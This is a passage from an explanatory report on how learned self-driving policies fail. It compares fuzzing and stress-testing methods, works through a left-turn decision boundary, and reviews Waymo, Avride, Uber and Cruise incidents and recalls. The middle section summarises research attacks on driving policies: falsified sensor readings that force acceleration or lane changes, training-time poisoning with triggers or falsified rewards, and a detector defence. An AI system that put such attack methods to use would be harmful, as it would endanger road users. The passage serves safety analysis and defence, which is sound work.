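| MDPFuzz | 291 | 15.2% | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 140 | 6.3% | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 188 | 7.9% | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 77 | 3.8% | 8.4 |
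| QDFuzz | 195 | 9.0% | 4.2 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes but the fewest kinds of crash. G-Model, which generates scenarios with the type of network used to generate images, found the most kinds. The crash counts for MDPFuzz and QDFuzz varied by more than half their average from run to run, so it is uncertain which of them found more in CARLA. The methods hardly ever found crashes from the same starting situations, so a developer who uses only one will miss most of what the others would find.

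The number of crashes a method finds is also a poor guide to how useful those crashes are for repairs. Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot on the crashes from each method, then tested it again with every method. SeqDivFuzz had found the fewest crashes, but its starts were the most varied, and retraining on its crashes reduced the number found by every method, by between 2% and 80%. After the robot was retrained on CureFuzz's crashes, random testing found 48% more crashes than before. An earlier study by He and colleagues reported a 73% drop in crashes after a similar repair, but checked it only with CureFuzz.

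The driving policy in this comparison failed in about 7% of random tests, so its failures were easy to find. Lin and colleagues studied policies that failed in fewer than 1 in 400 random tests, and counted the tests needed to find the first failure. Their method, Prior Random Testing, first tests the starting conditions that the tester judges hardest, then spreads the remaining tests evenly.

In a task where a cart has to balance a pole, this took 63 tests on average, compared with 492 for random testing, 2,183 for CureFuzz and 2,341 for MDPFuzz. The two fuzzers did worse than random testing because they look for low rewards, and in this task every successful run earns the same reward, even if it nearly failed.

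The ranking changed in Mountain Car, where low rewards surround the failure region. MDPFuzz needed 96 tests, not counting its 2,000 preparatory runs, while Prior Random Testing needed 444 and random testing needed 2,177. Prior Random Testing was slower than MDPFuzz because it relied on a slightly wrong guess about the hardest starts. For a humanoid with 47 starting values, Prior Random Testing was fastest on average, but its small lead over CureFuzz could be due to chance.

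The best choice therefore depends on what the tester has access to and wants to know.

| Method | What the tester needs | What the search favours | Variety of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indago | Log of the policy's training | Starts with high predicted risk | Can return to known failures |
| STARLA | Q-values and runs with known outcomes | Runs that resemble past failures | Not in either 2026 comparison |
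| MDPFuzz | States and rewards | Low reward, unfamiliar states | Low in CARLA |
| CureFuzz | States and rewards | Low reward, novelty, sensitivity | Fairly high in CARLA |
| Adaptive stress testing | Control of the simulator's random events | Most likely path to failure | Tends to repeat one type |
| Feng and colleagues' testbed | Driving records, control of simulated traffic | Precise estimate of the crash rate | Covers several crash types |
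| Prior Random Testing | Knowledge of which starts are hard | Hard starts, then even coverage | Most evenly spread tests |

### Are the failures avoidable, likely and real?

A search for crashes readily produces ones that no driver could avoid, such as hitting a pedestrian who steps out one metre in front of a fast car. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report that adaptive stress testing tends to find these unavoidable failures and to repeat the same types of failure. They reduced both problems by building knowledge of driving into the search.

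Kang and colleagues excluded unavoidable crashes by counting a crash only if a second, separately trained policy got through the same situation. The second policy's success shows that the crash was avoidable, but this method discards any fault that both policies share. In CARLA, the second policy failed 2.5% of random tests, so the method probably discarded some real faults.

An avoidable failure may still be very unlikely in use. In a navigation game, He and colleagues found that G-Model's crashes clustered at the edges of the permitted starting positions. The share of a fuzzer's tests that crash also doesn't indicate the failure rate in use, because fuzzers deliberately return to promising situations. Of the methods described here, only those of Uesato and colleagues and of Feng and colleagues weight each failure by how often its situation would arise.

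It is largely unknown whether these failures would happen outside the simulator, because all the results in this section come from simulation except the track tests by Feng and colleagues. Lin and colleagues also fixed the simulator's random events to make each test repeatable, so a failure they found might not recur under slightly different conditions. Developers can try to reproduce a particular failure on a test track, but a search in simulation cannot find a failure whose cause is missing from the simulator, such as a range sensor that reads 3 metres too long.

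### When a search finds nothing

Lin and colleagues ran G-Model 20 times on their Mountain Car policy, with up to 100,000 tests in each run. It found no failure in 19 of the runs because it kept concentrating its tests on the wrong part of the range. Random testing needed only about 2,200 tests on average to find a failure.

A tester who saw only one of those 19 runs might conclude that the policy was almost perfect. If the tests had been random, 100,000 passes would support a failure rate below 3 in 100,000 by the 3 ÷ p rule, but the true rate was about 56 in 100,000. The rule doesn't apply to a guided search, because the search selects tests using predictions of where failures are. If those predictions are wrong, more tests of the same kind add little.

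Uesato and colleagues suggest running guided and random tests side by side, which requires at most twice as much testing as random tests alone. If the random tests find several failures, the tester uses their estimate of the failure rate. Otherwise, the tester uses the estimate from the guided tests. If neither method finds a failure, the random tests still provide an upper limit on the failure rate in the simulator.

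## How do learned driving policies fail?

In published tests, learned driving policies rely on other cars to give way, ignore traffic rules that their reward left out, and get stuck on unfamiliar roads, even without an attacker. An attacker who can alter a policy's sensor readings can also make it speed up, brake or change lanes. Nearly all of this evidence comes from research policies in simulation, because companies disclose little about the networks in their cars.

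### What companies say about their training

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a Driver that plans the car's path, a Simulator, and a Critic that grades the driving. The Driver trains in the Simulator by reinforcement learning. The Critic also picks out poor driving in records of real driverless trips, and Waymo turns these cases into training examples of better behaviour. The full-size networks are too large to run in a car, so smaller networks trained to copy them do the driving.

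Tesla has said less. Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions* reproduces the release notes for a 2026 version of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes while a human driver watches the road. The notes list an upgraded reinforcement learning stage, new rewards for handling small animals better, and training on difficult traffic lights that customers' cars had encountered. Tesla's *Article 39*, a filing for European approval, states that the core network learns to imitate good human driving. Together, the documents suggest that Tesla starts with imitation and refines the result with reinforcement learning, but neither shows how much the second stage changes.

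Plus' *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training driverless trucks to handle rare interactions, such as a driver who hesitates on a slip road and then darts out. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* groups Wayve and Waabi with Tesla as developers of end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. The term "end-to-end" describes a network's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't show whether a company trains its network with reinforcement learning.

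Waymo's post and Tesla's release notes don't give the reward function or the size of the onboard network. Outsiders also can't run these networks to look for sensitive directions, the way Korkmaz did with Atari policies.

### Learning from scratch, from people or from a teacher

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a research policy from Apple that learned to drive entirely by reinforcement. In its simulator, Gigaflow, the same network controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian, and it never sees human driving. Each road user gets its own random reward weights, so most behave sensibly, some run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. The policy covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on eight graphics processors. It then averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation among copies of itself.

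The researchers also tested the Gigaflow policy on Waymax, a simulator that recreates scenes from Waymo's recordings. The other cars follow the paths of real drivers but adjust their speed by a simple rule. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. After reviewing them all, the researchers judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, another car swerved into the policy's car or the scene began with a collision already under way. This is plausible because the recorded human drivers also "collide" in 0.61% of such scenes, compared with about 0.43% for the policy.

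Still, five collisions are more than one would expect from the self-play record. Each scene lasts 8 to 14 seconds, so the policy caused an avoidable collision about once every 20 to 34 hours of driving, whereas in self-play it went years between collisions. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the scenes include many merges and turns, and imperfect sensor data or erratic traffic contributed to the five collisions. But the gap is so large that a policy's failure rate among its own copies is a poor guide to its failure rate in other traffic.

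Other policies learn from a teacher. *TerraTransfer* (2026) trains a teacher by self-play on real street maps, without recorded human driving, then uses that teacher to train an end-to-end policy. *DriveZero* (2026), which also uses a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, found no consistent advantage in letting the teacher control up to ten other vehicles as well, even with twice as many training updates. A student that only copies its teacher may, like other imitation learners, make small errors that compound. Waymo's onboard networks also learn from larger ones, so they could have the same problem unless their training corrects for it.

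People may not understand what a policy that learned from reward alone is about to do. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such policies can behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with human drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues added a small amount of human data because pure self-play produces conventions they call "alien".

### Turning across traffic

Suppose a car in a country that drives on the right is waiting to turn left across an oncoming lane. It accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and has to travel 16 metres to clear the lane, which takes 4 seconds. An oncoming car at distance d and speed v arrives in d ÷ v seconds. If it arrives while the turning car is still in the lane, they collide unless someone brakes.

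A sensible policy adds a buffer of b seconds and goes only if

d ÷ v > 4 + b.

On a graph of the oncoming car's distance d against its speed v, the decision boundary between "go" and "wait" is the line d = (4 + b) × v. The collision line, d = 4v, lies just below it, and the buffer b determines the gap between them.

The policy doesn't know the true speed, only the reading. If the reading is too low, the oncoming car seems to need longer to arrive, and a gap that is too short can look long enough. For this to happen, the reading has to be below

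true speed × 4 ÷ (4 + b).

With a buffer of 1 second, the sensor would have to underestimate the speed by more than 20%. With a buffer of 0.2 seconds, an underestimate of 5% can be enough.

For example, an oncoming car that is 78 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) will arrive in 3.9 seconds, so the right choice is to wait. If the sensor reads 18 metres per second, the estimated arrival time is 4.3 seconds. A policy with the 0.2-second buffer then pulls out, because the reading is below its boundary of 18.6 metres per second, while a policy with the 1-second buffer still waits, because its boundary is 15.6.

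A speed estimate that stays too low for a second or two is much more dangerous than one that fluctuates. One wrong reading need not cause a crash, because the turning car moves only 1 metre in the first second and can still stop if the next readings are correct. After two seconds it has moved 4 metres and may already be in the oncoming lane, where stopping could be worse than continuing.

Training can push the boundary towards the collision line, because waiting takes time and most rewards favour progress. The behaviour of the simulated traffic also affects the boundary. If the oncoming driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, the oncoming car arrives after 4.3 seconds and the turn succeeds. A policy trained among drivers who always do this would learn to treat a gap of 3.9 seconds as safe. Its boundary would then lie on the wrong side of the collision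 line, so it would pull out even with a perfect speed reading, and an oncoming driver who was looking at a phone would hit it.

Sisask and colleagues found signs of this in their Tartu policy. They set up 63 scenes in which two copies of the policy approached a junction, one on the main road and one on a side road with a give-way line, timed to collide if neither slowed. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. When the researchers hid the give-way line from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scene. The copies had learned a way of sharing the junction that barely depended on the line, whereas a human driver on the main road expects the car on the side road to wait.

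### Failures without an attacker

The same policy treated pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped in 39% of the 64 scenes where someone was waiting at a crossing. When the pedestrian walked across at a fixed pace, the car stopped in 14% of scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and passed in front in 15%. The reward had no term for giving way to pedestrians.

The policy also received no penalty for ignoring a stop sign. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62% of them, the car had no one to give way to. In 24%, it gave way but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. Whether this policy stops depends on whether another car is coming, so if it fails to detect an approaching car, nothing else makes it stop.

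CARLA's roads were new to the policy, which had trained only on a map of Tartu. It sometimes stopped halfway through a tight turn even though it had enough room to finish, probably because it had not seen such turns in training. When it pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car, both braked in time, but then neither moved again. Such blockages occurred in 17% of the CARLA scenarios. They are less serious than a crash, though a car that stops across a junction can endanger others.

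One part of the simulation gap was easy to close. Early versions of the policy made almost no progress in CARLA because the cars there respond differently to the controls, so the policy steered too much or too little. Sisask and colleagues solved this by randomly varying the strength of the steering and acceleration during training, without including the variation in the policy's inputs. Randomisation works here because the developer knows what differs between the two simulators, but it can't prepare a policy for a difference that nobody thought to vary.

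Bad weather and sensor noise have also exposed failures. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) used corrupted sensor data to test several driving models, including UniAD and VAD, two planners that learned from recordings of human driving. Their planned paths stayed accurate on average, but in simulated extreme weather their relative collision rate reached 908%, where 100% means no deterioration. Even an average error of half a metre matters a great deal if it occurs next to a parked lorry. The result also shows that fragile driving is not limited to reinforcement learning.

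*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) added random noise to the lidar readings (distances measured with laser pulses) of policies trained by reinforcement learning. In 500 scenes from Waymo's recordings, policies that had also learned to predict danger kept higher rewards and had fewer safety violations than ordinary ones, but only at low to moderate noise. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) runs such tests outside simulation. For each camera or lidar disturbance, it records whether the system completes its drive and, if not, how it fails.

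### What an attacker can do

The survey by Demontis and colleagues lists fourteen attacks on driving tasks. Some use a painted pattern or an added object on the road, which requires no access to the car and usually makes it leave its lane. Others change the sensor data. Others tamper with training so that the policy drives normally until a trigger appears. In one case, the behaviour of a nearby car triggers a collision.

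The survey also separates attacks by what the attacker must know. A white-box attacker knows the network's weights, which is unrealistic for most outsiders but shows how much harm an attack could do. A black-box attacker sees only the inputs and outputs.

*Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms* (Zhang, Azad and colleagues, 2023) tests black-box attacks on two policies in highway-env, a simple motorway simulator. One policy chooses among five actions, such as "change lane to the left" or "accelerate", and the other sets steering and acceleration directly. The attacker has already broken into the car's sensor system and can alter every reading at every step. The attacker tries to make the first policy accelerate all the time and the second turn right at full throttle. The table shows the average reward per episode, out of a theoretical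 maximum of 450.

| Condition | Five actions | Direct steering and acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no attack | 311 | 233 |
| Original policy, attacked | 108 | 45 |
| Retrained policy, attacked | 111 | 62 |
| Retrained policy, no attack | 149 | 91 |

Retraining the policies on attacked readings hardly helped, and it cut their ordinary reward by more than half. However, the retraining was brief, at no more than 10,000 steps. The study doesn't report a collision rate, so the table doesn't show how much of the lost reward comes from crashes and how much from driving in the wrong lane.

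The attack was also less subtle than its description suggests. The researchers describe its limit as a 10% deviation in each sensor value, but the policies receive positions on a scale where 1 stands for 100 metres, and the attack may change inputs by up to 0.2. If that limit applies to a single position, another car can appear 20 metres from where it really is, an error that would also make many human drivers change lanes badly.

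Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, measured crashes over 1,000 episodes in the same simulator. Their white-box attacker forced a policy to brake in the middle of the lane, speed up constantly or keep switching lanes. They also built a detector that stops the car when activity inside the network looks unusual, and they report that it prevents the crashes the attacks cause.

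However, they set the detector to raise a false alarm on 10% of ordinary observations. An episode has up to 40 decisions, so if false alarms were independent, only about 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰) of full-length ordinary episodes would finish without one. A detector that stops the car in almost every episode will prevent crashes whether or not it recognises attacks. Pintor and colleagues tested detection on one random moment from each episode, which can't reveal this problem.

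A lower reward may mean only a slower or less comfortable ride, so Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained an attacker that is rewarded only for collisions. It plans over many steps so that individually harmless changes add up to a crash. The policy under attack controls only the car's acceleration, based on the car's motion and the six nearest vehicles. Training against this attacker raised the policy's success rate by at least 27.9% compared with earlier robust methods. The attacker in *Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025) first learns from examples of successful attacks, and then causes more collisions than earlier attackers.

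Training a driving policy against constant attack can make it drive worse. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) compared a policy attacked at every step of training with one attacked only at a limited number of critical moments. The first drove too aggressively even when nobody attacked it, apparently because it had seen too little ordinary traffic. The second had a 27% lower collision rate under constant attack, even though only the first had trained under those conditions.

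Hosseini and Qadir attacked the training of a driving policy that steers by camera, in a study summarised by Duckietown, an open-source platform for small robot cars. The policy drove in circles after training on slightly altered images, and drove the wrong way along the road after training with falsified rewards. Both attacks require access to the developer's training system. The researchers ran their experiments in simulation and left tests on the real robots for later.

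### Do commercial cars have the same weaknesses?

A carmaker could fairly object that these policies are too rudimentary to tell us much about the software in a robotaxi. The five-action lane-change policy trained for 20,000 steps, while Gigaflow's trained for more than a trillion. The lane-change policy also earned only 69% of the maximum reward before anyone attacked it.

The objection is strongest for ordinary failures. Sisask and colleagues largely followed Gigaflow's approach, but with a network a tenth of the size. Their better policy collided in 2.2% of Waymax scenes, about five times as often as Gigaflow's. Gigaflow's policy also rarely ran red lights, although its reward for them was apparently very similar to that of Sisask and colleagues. More training and larger networks may therefore remove many of these failures, though the projects used different maps, which could explain some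 of the difference. Scale is less reassuring against a deliberate opponent, since KataGo was superhuman at Go and still lost to attackers that amateurs could beat.

Commercial cars can also have better sensors. Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar, which tracks the speed of other vehicles. In the left-turn example, radar could correct a camera's 10% error. But it wouldn't help a policy that depends on the oncoming driver braking, which pulls out even when every sensor is accurate. Tesla's system, by contrast, uses eight cameras and relies on a human driver to catch its mistakes.

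The attacks on sensor readings may matter less for real cars than their results suggest, because someone who can rewrite every reading in a moving car may have simpler ways to make it crash. Painted patterns and objects on the road are a more plausible threat, but Demontis and colleagues found that only a few studies consider physically feasible attacks, and that most had no test on a real car.

The remaining option is to add checks, such as Waymo's separate layer for vetting planned paths. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo competes with companies that build such systems, so his judgement is not neutral, but it implies that Waymo would not trust a learned policy on its own.

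How much an added layer helps depends on what it can recognise and how much delay the developer accepts. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) added a layer to VAD that adjusts planned paths and checks them for obstacles. Over 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97. Collisions per kilometre fell more sharply, from 8.2 to 5.6, because the car also travelled further. On the first 36 routes, removing the layer's incentive to make progress reduced collisions from 10 to 2, but also reduced completed routes from 22 to 15. VAD is far too weak to drive a commercial car, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to commercial systems, but any such layer has to balance safety against progress.

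Published results for commercial systems usually describe the whole system rather than the policy. Tesla reports that its cars passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests in six European cities, with no safety-critical events. The company evidently considers the remaining failures, about 77, minor. Tesla also argues in its filing that the system should not be judged only by its manoeuvres, because the supervising driver is part of the safety design. A low collision rate can therefore come from a good policy, or from a poor one whose mistakes the driver or an onboard check usually corrects in time.

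## What do accidents and recalls of driverless cars show?

Fleets of driverless cars have repeated the same mistake many times, in some cases after the company believed it had fixed the problem. Waymo's cars have still crashed much less often than human drivers. None of the published investigations of Waymo, Avride, Uber and Cruise has traced a crash to the decision boundary of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Waymo trains its driving software partly by that method, but its recall report on school buses doesn't mention the method. The cases are therefore evidence about hidden failures of driving software in general, and any link to the weak points in Atari or Go policies is an inference.

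### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Drivers in Georgia and Texas must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street towards the right side of such a bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week.

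Austin's school district had documented 19 such incidents by late November. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

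Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car then drove on to clear the path. The older feature hadn't caused this problem with the old predictions, so the failure required the combination. A network that brakes in glare and in spray, but not when both are present, fails in a similar way. Waymo doesn't specify whether a learned network or a hand-written rule made the final decision to drive on.

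Waymo also does not explain why its tests missed the fault. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, so the fault appeared after only about a week and perhaps two million miles of driving. If Waymo tested the release on public roads in July and August, its cars would have met few school buses, because schools were on holiday for most of that time.

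Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October and sent a correction to all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December the company filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. It also believed the correction had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

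### What happened after the fix

The Austin district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo had announced software changes. The rollout lasted until 17 November, so some of the cars may still have been running the old version, and these incidents don't show that the fix failed. Stronger evidence comes from The Washington Times (2025), which reported that Austin officials pointed to at least three incidents after the rollout had ended. In one, on 1 December, a Waymo car passed a bus that was boarding students and had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, a district official told Fox Business (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*).

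The best-documented case after the fix has a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, in clear, dry weather, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road, the first vehicle in its direction to do so. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped, one of them directly behind the Waymo.

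Here the car stopped correctly and sent the right query, but the person responsible for answering it made a mistake. A developer who tested only the driving software would not have found this problem.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix was complete on 17 November 2025, as International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) also reports. The problem therefore continued after the fix, but the fix may still have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between then and the query. If the cars had passed buses at a constant weekly rate throughout, about 85% of the incidents would have come after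 the fix. A share of 55% would also count as "most", but would suggest a large improvement. Outsiders can't work out the share because NHTSA treats the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March". This is some evidence of progress, but schools were closed for part of that period, and a citation requires someone to record the car and report it. The first event in Waymo's own chronology led to no citation. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the company has also declined the district's request to keep its cars away from schools while students board and leave buses. The article places all 19 Austin incidents after the update. That can't be right for most of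 them, because Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, was already asking Waymo about the 19 on 24 November, one week after the rollout ended.

### Floods, construction zones and lane changes

Waymo has also had to correct how its cars respond to flooded roads. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo acknowledges that on faster roads a car might detect a flooded lane it could not safely cross and slow down but not stop. Driving into standing water can make a car lose control. Of all the faults, this one most resembles a misplaced decision boundary, because the car detected the danger and still chose the wrong action, though a hand-written rule with a badly chosen threshold would look the same from outside. NHTSA notes that, as an interim remedy, Waymo updated its maps and tightened the weather limits within which the cars operate. This narrowed the operational design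 domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work, while Waymo looked for a better remedy.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled cars that could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed, according to NHTSA. According to the agency's records, Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. In November, it paused driverless freeway rides again after further incidents in construction zones.

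Two kinds of situation caused trouble again after a repair. This gives less reason to hope that patches will last longer on the road than they did in Go. Construction zones vary so much that a patch for the known cases may leave others uncovered, even though no opponent is searching for them. The January bus incident limits what this pattern shows, because the second failure there had little to do with the first.

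Avride, a smaller company that works with Uber, had trouble with more basic driving. NHTSA opened investigation PE26003 on 6 May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, according to The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or into their path, failed to slow for stopped or slow vehicles, and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. One person suffered a minor injury. NHTSA raised possible "inappropriate assertiveness", and Avride replied that its incidents per mile had steadily fallen.

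On 20 August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because older software could change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. That description covers the lane changes but doesn't appear to cover the failure to slow for stopped vehicles. All 16 crashes happened with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The road trials exposed the faults, as intended, but through crashes that the monitors didn't prevent.

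In October 2026 NHTSA began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The allegation is so far unconfirmed. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes.

### Tempe, 2018, and San Francisco, 2023

Two older cases caused far more harm, and investigators explained them in more detail. On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. According to the NTSB's final report from 2019, the car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was then moving at about 44 miles per hour (71 km/h) and was still more than 100 metres away, which left ample room to stop.

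The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated an unknown object without a history as stationary, and it might predict that a vehicle or bicycle would stay in its lane. The software therefore repeatedly failed to register that she was moving steadily across the road. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, to stop the car from reacting to false alarms, and this used up nearly all the remaining time. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

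This was flicker of the kind described earlier, but it arose in the perception software and was harmful because it erased the car's memory. No planner that received such predictions could have chosen correctly between braking and keeping speed. Uber's design did not allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and tests based on the same assumption would not have included one. Uber relied on the safety driver as the last defence. The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone as the probable cause, and Uber's poor management of safety as a contributing factor.

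On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, which is sensible after a minor crash. But the pedestrian was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles per hour, which added to her serious injuries.

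Cruise recalled 950 cars and estimated that, without a repair, a similar collision could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver. Even at a rate of one collision per 10 million miles, it would probably have had no such collision over that distance, so road experience alone was unlikely to reveal the fault. A simulated test could have revealed it, but only if someone had thought to put a person under the car after a crash and ask what the car should do next.

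### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Despite these failures, there is a large body of evidence that Waymo's cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) gives the company's results for more than 170 million driverless miles up to December 2025. Waymo's cars had 82% to 92% fewer crashes than an average human driver would have over the same distance in the same cities, across three categories: crashes that deployed an airbag, crashes that caused any injury, and crashes that caused a serious injury or death. By September 2026, Waymo estimated that its cars had avoided 841 injuries over 271 million miles, or about one every 320,000 miles.

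In its published comparisons with human drivers, Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must send to NHTSA and derives the human crash rate from police records. It counts crashes regardless of fault, so its total includes those in which another driver hits a stationary Waymo from behind. It also raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police.

That last adjustment can't explain the result, even if it is open to doubt. If the police miss a third of injury crashes, the adjustment raises the human rate by half, and an 82% reduction against the adjusted rate is still a 73% reduction against the raw one.

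Other objections are harder to quantify. The human average includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers, and many old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be a tougher standard. Waymo also decides where and when its cars drive, and can withdraw them from freeways when something goes wrong there, which most human drivers can't do. The company also does the analysis itself. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that it is too early to draw conclusions about deaths, which are much rarer than injuries.

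The reduction in injuries is probably real and large, but it is an average over all of Waymo's driving, so it can't show that the cars are safe in every situation.

### Why a low average can hide a repeatable failure

None of the known school-bus incidents ended in a collision, so even ten times as many like them would not have changed Waymo's crash rate. Even if some had caused collisions, the effect on the rate might have been too small to notice. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 18 million miles in the nine weeks when the faulty release was in wide use. Suppose it normally has one injury crash per million miles, and that one illegal pass in 1,000 injures a child. Twelve passes would then add 0.012 expected injuries to the 18 from ordinary crashes. Nobody could detect that increase in the total, though a parent would reasonably consider the illegal passing a serious defect.

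A cumulative average also mixes software versions, so it can hide a fault in one of them. The 18 million miles are about a tenth of the 170 million in the comparison. If the faulty release had doubled the rate of injury crashes during its nine weeks in use, Waymo's overall reduction relative to human drivers would have fallen only from 82% to about 80%.

Failures of this kind should be measured per encounter rather than per mile. Waymo's 12 citations correspond to about one per 1.5 million miles. That rate would be the same whether its cars had met 12,000 stopped school buses over the period covered and been cited at 1 in 1,000 of them, or had met 120 and been cited at 1 in 10.

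Education Week (2026) reports that some of the security videos also show human drivers passing stopped buses alongside the automated cars, and that the Los Angeles school district had no documented violations around its buses. Waymo may therefore be right that its updated cars do better than people. But human drivers pass buses for many different reasons, whereas a fault in shared software recurs wherever the situation that triggers it occurs.

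### What crash reports leave out

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under a standing order. Companies don't have to report a vehicle that illegally passes a bus without a collision, so this system alone would not have revealed the bus problem. A video first revealed it, followed by footage from cameras that a school district had fitted to its buses. A city without such cameras might have had as many incidents and recorded none, which is one possible explanation for the clean record in Los Angeles.

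Counts of the same problem differ widely, depending on who counted and what qualified.

| Who counted | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 12 | Citations it linked to the recalled fault, up to 14 November 2025 |
| Austin school district | 19 | Incidents it had documented by 24 November 2025 |
| Austin school district | 20 | Citations it had issued by 5 December 2025, according to The Washington Times |
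| Atlanta schools | 6 | Violations they recorded |
| NHTSA, in the 2026 query | 8 | Austin citations it lists under "other" incidents, according to Bot Mutiny |
| NHTSA, in the 2026 query | Confidential | All incidents |

A crash report can also suggest a fault where there may be none. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked car on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. The collision counts against Waymo in the statistics, though possibly no driver could have avoided it. The statistics don't include the incident in Austin eleven days earlier, when a car illegally passed a bus. Reports may also be incomplete. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA about the San Francisco crash left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

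NHTSA's questions to Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) are a good guide to what a crash report lacks. The agency asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, the missing figure needed to calculate an incident rate. For each incident, it asked for the exact software version, any part played by remote assistants, and video starting at least 30 seconds beforehand. It also asked for the car's planned path, its predictions of where other road users would go, and a brief explanation of the decision.

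An investigator could use such records to distinguish a wrong prediction from a wrong choice of action, as the NTSB did in Tempe. The records would still not show the margin, which only the company can measure by rerunning the same network on slightly altered inputs.

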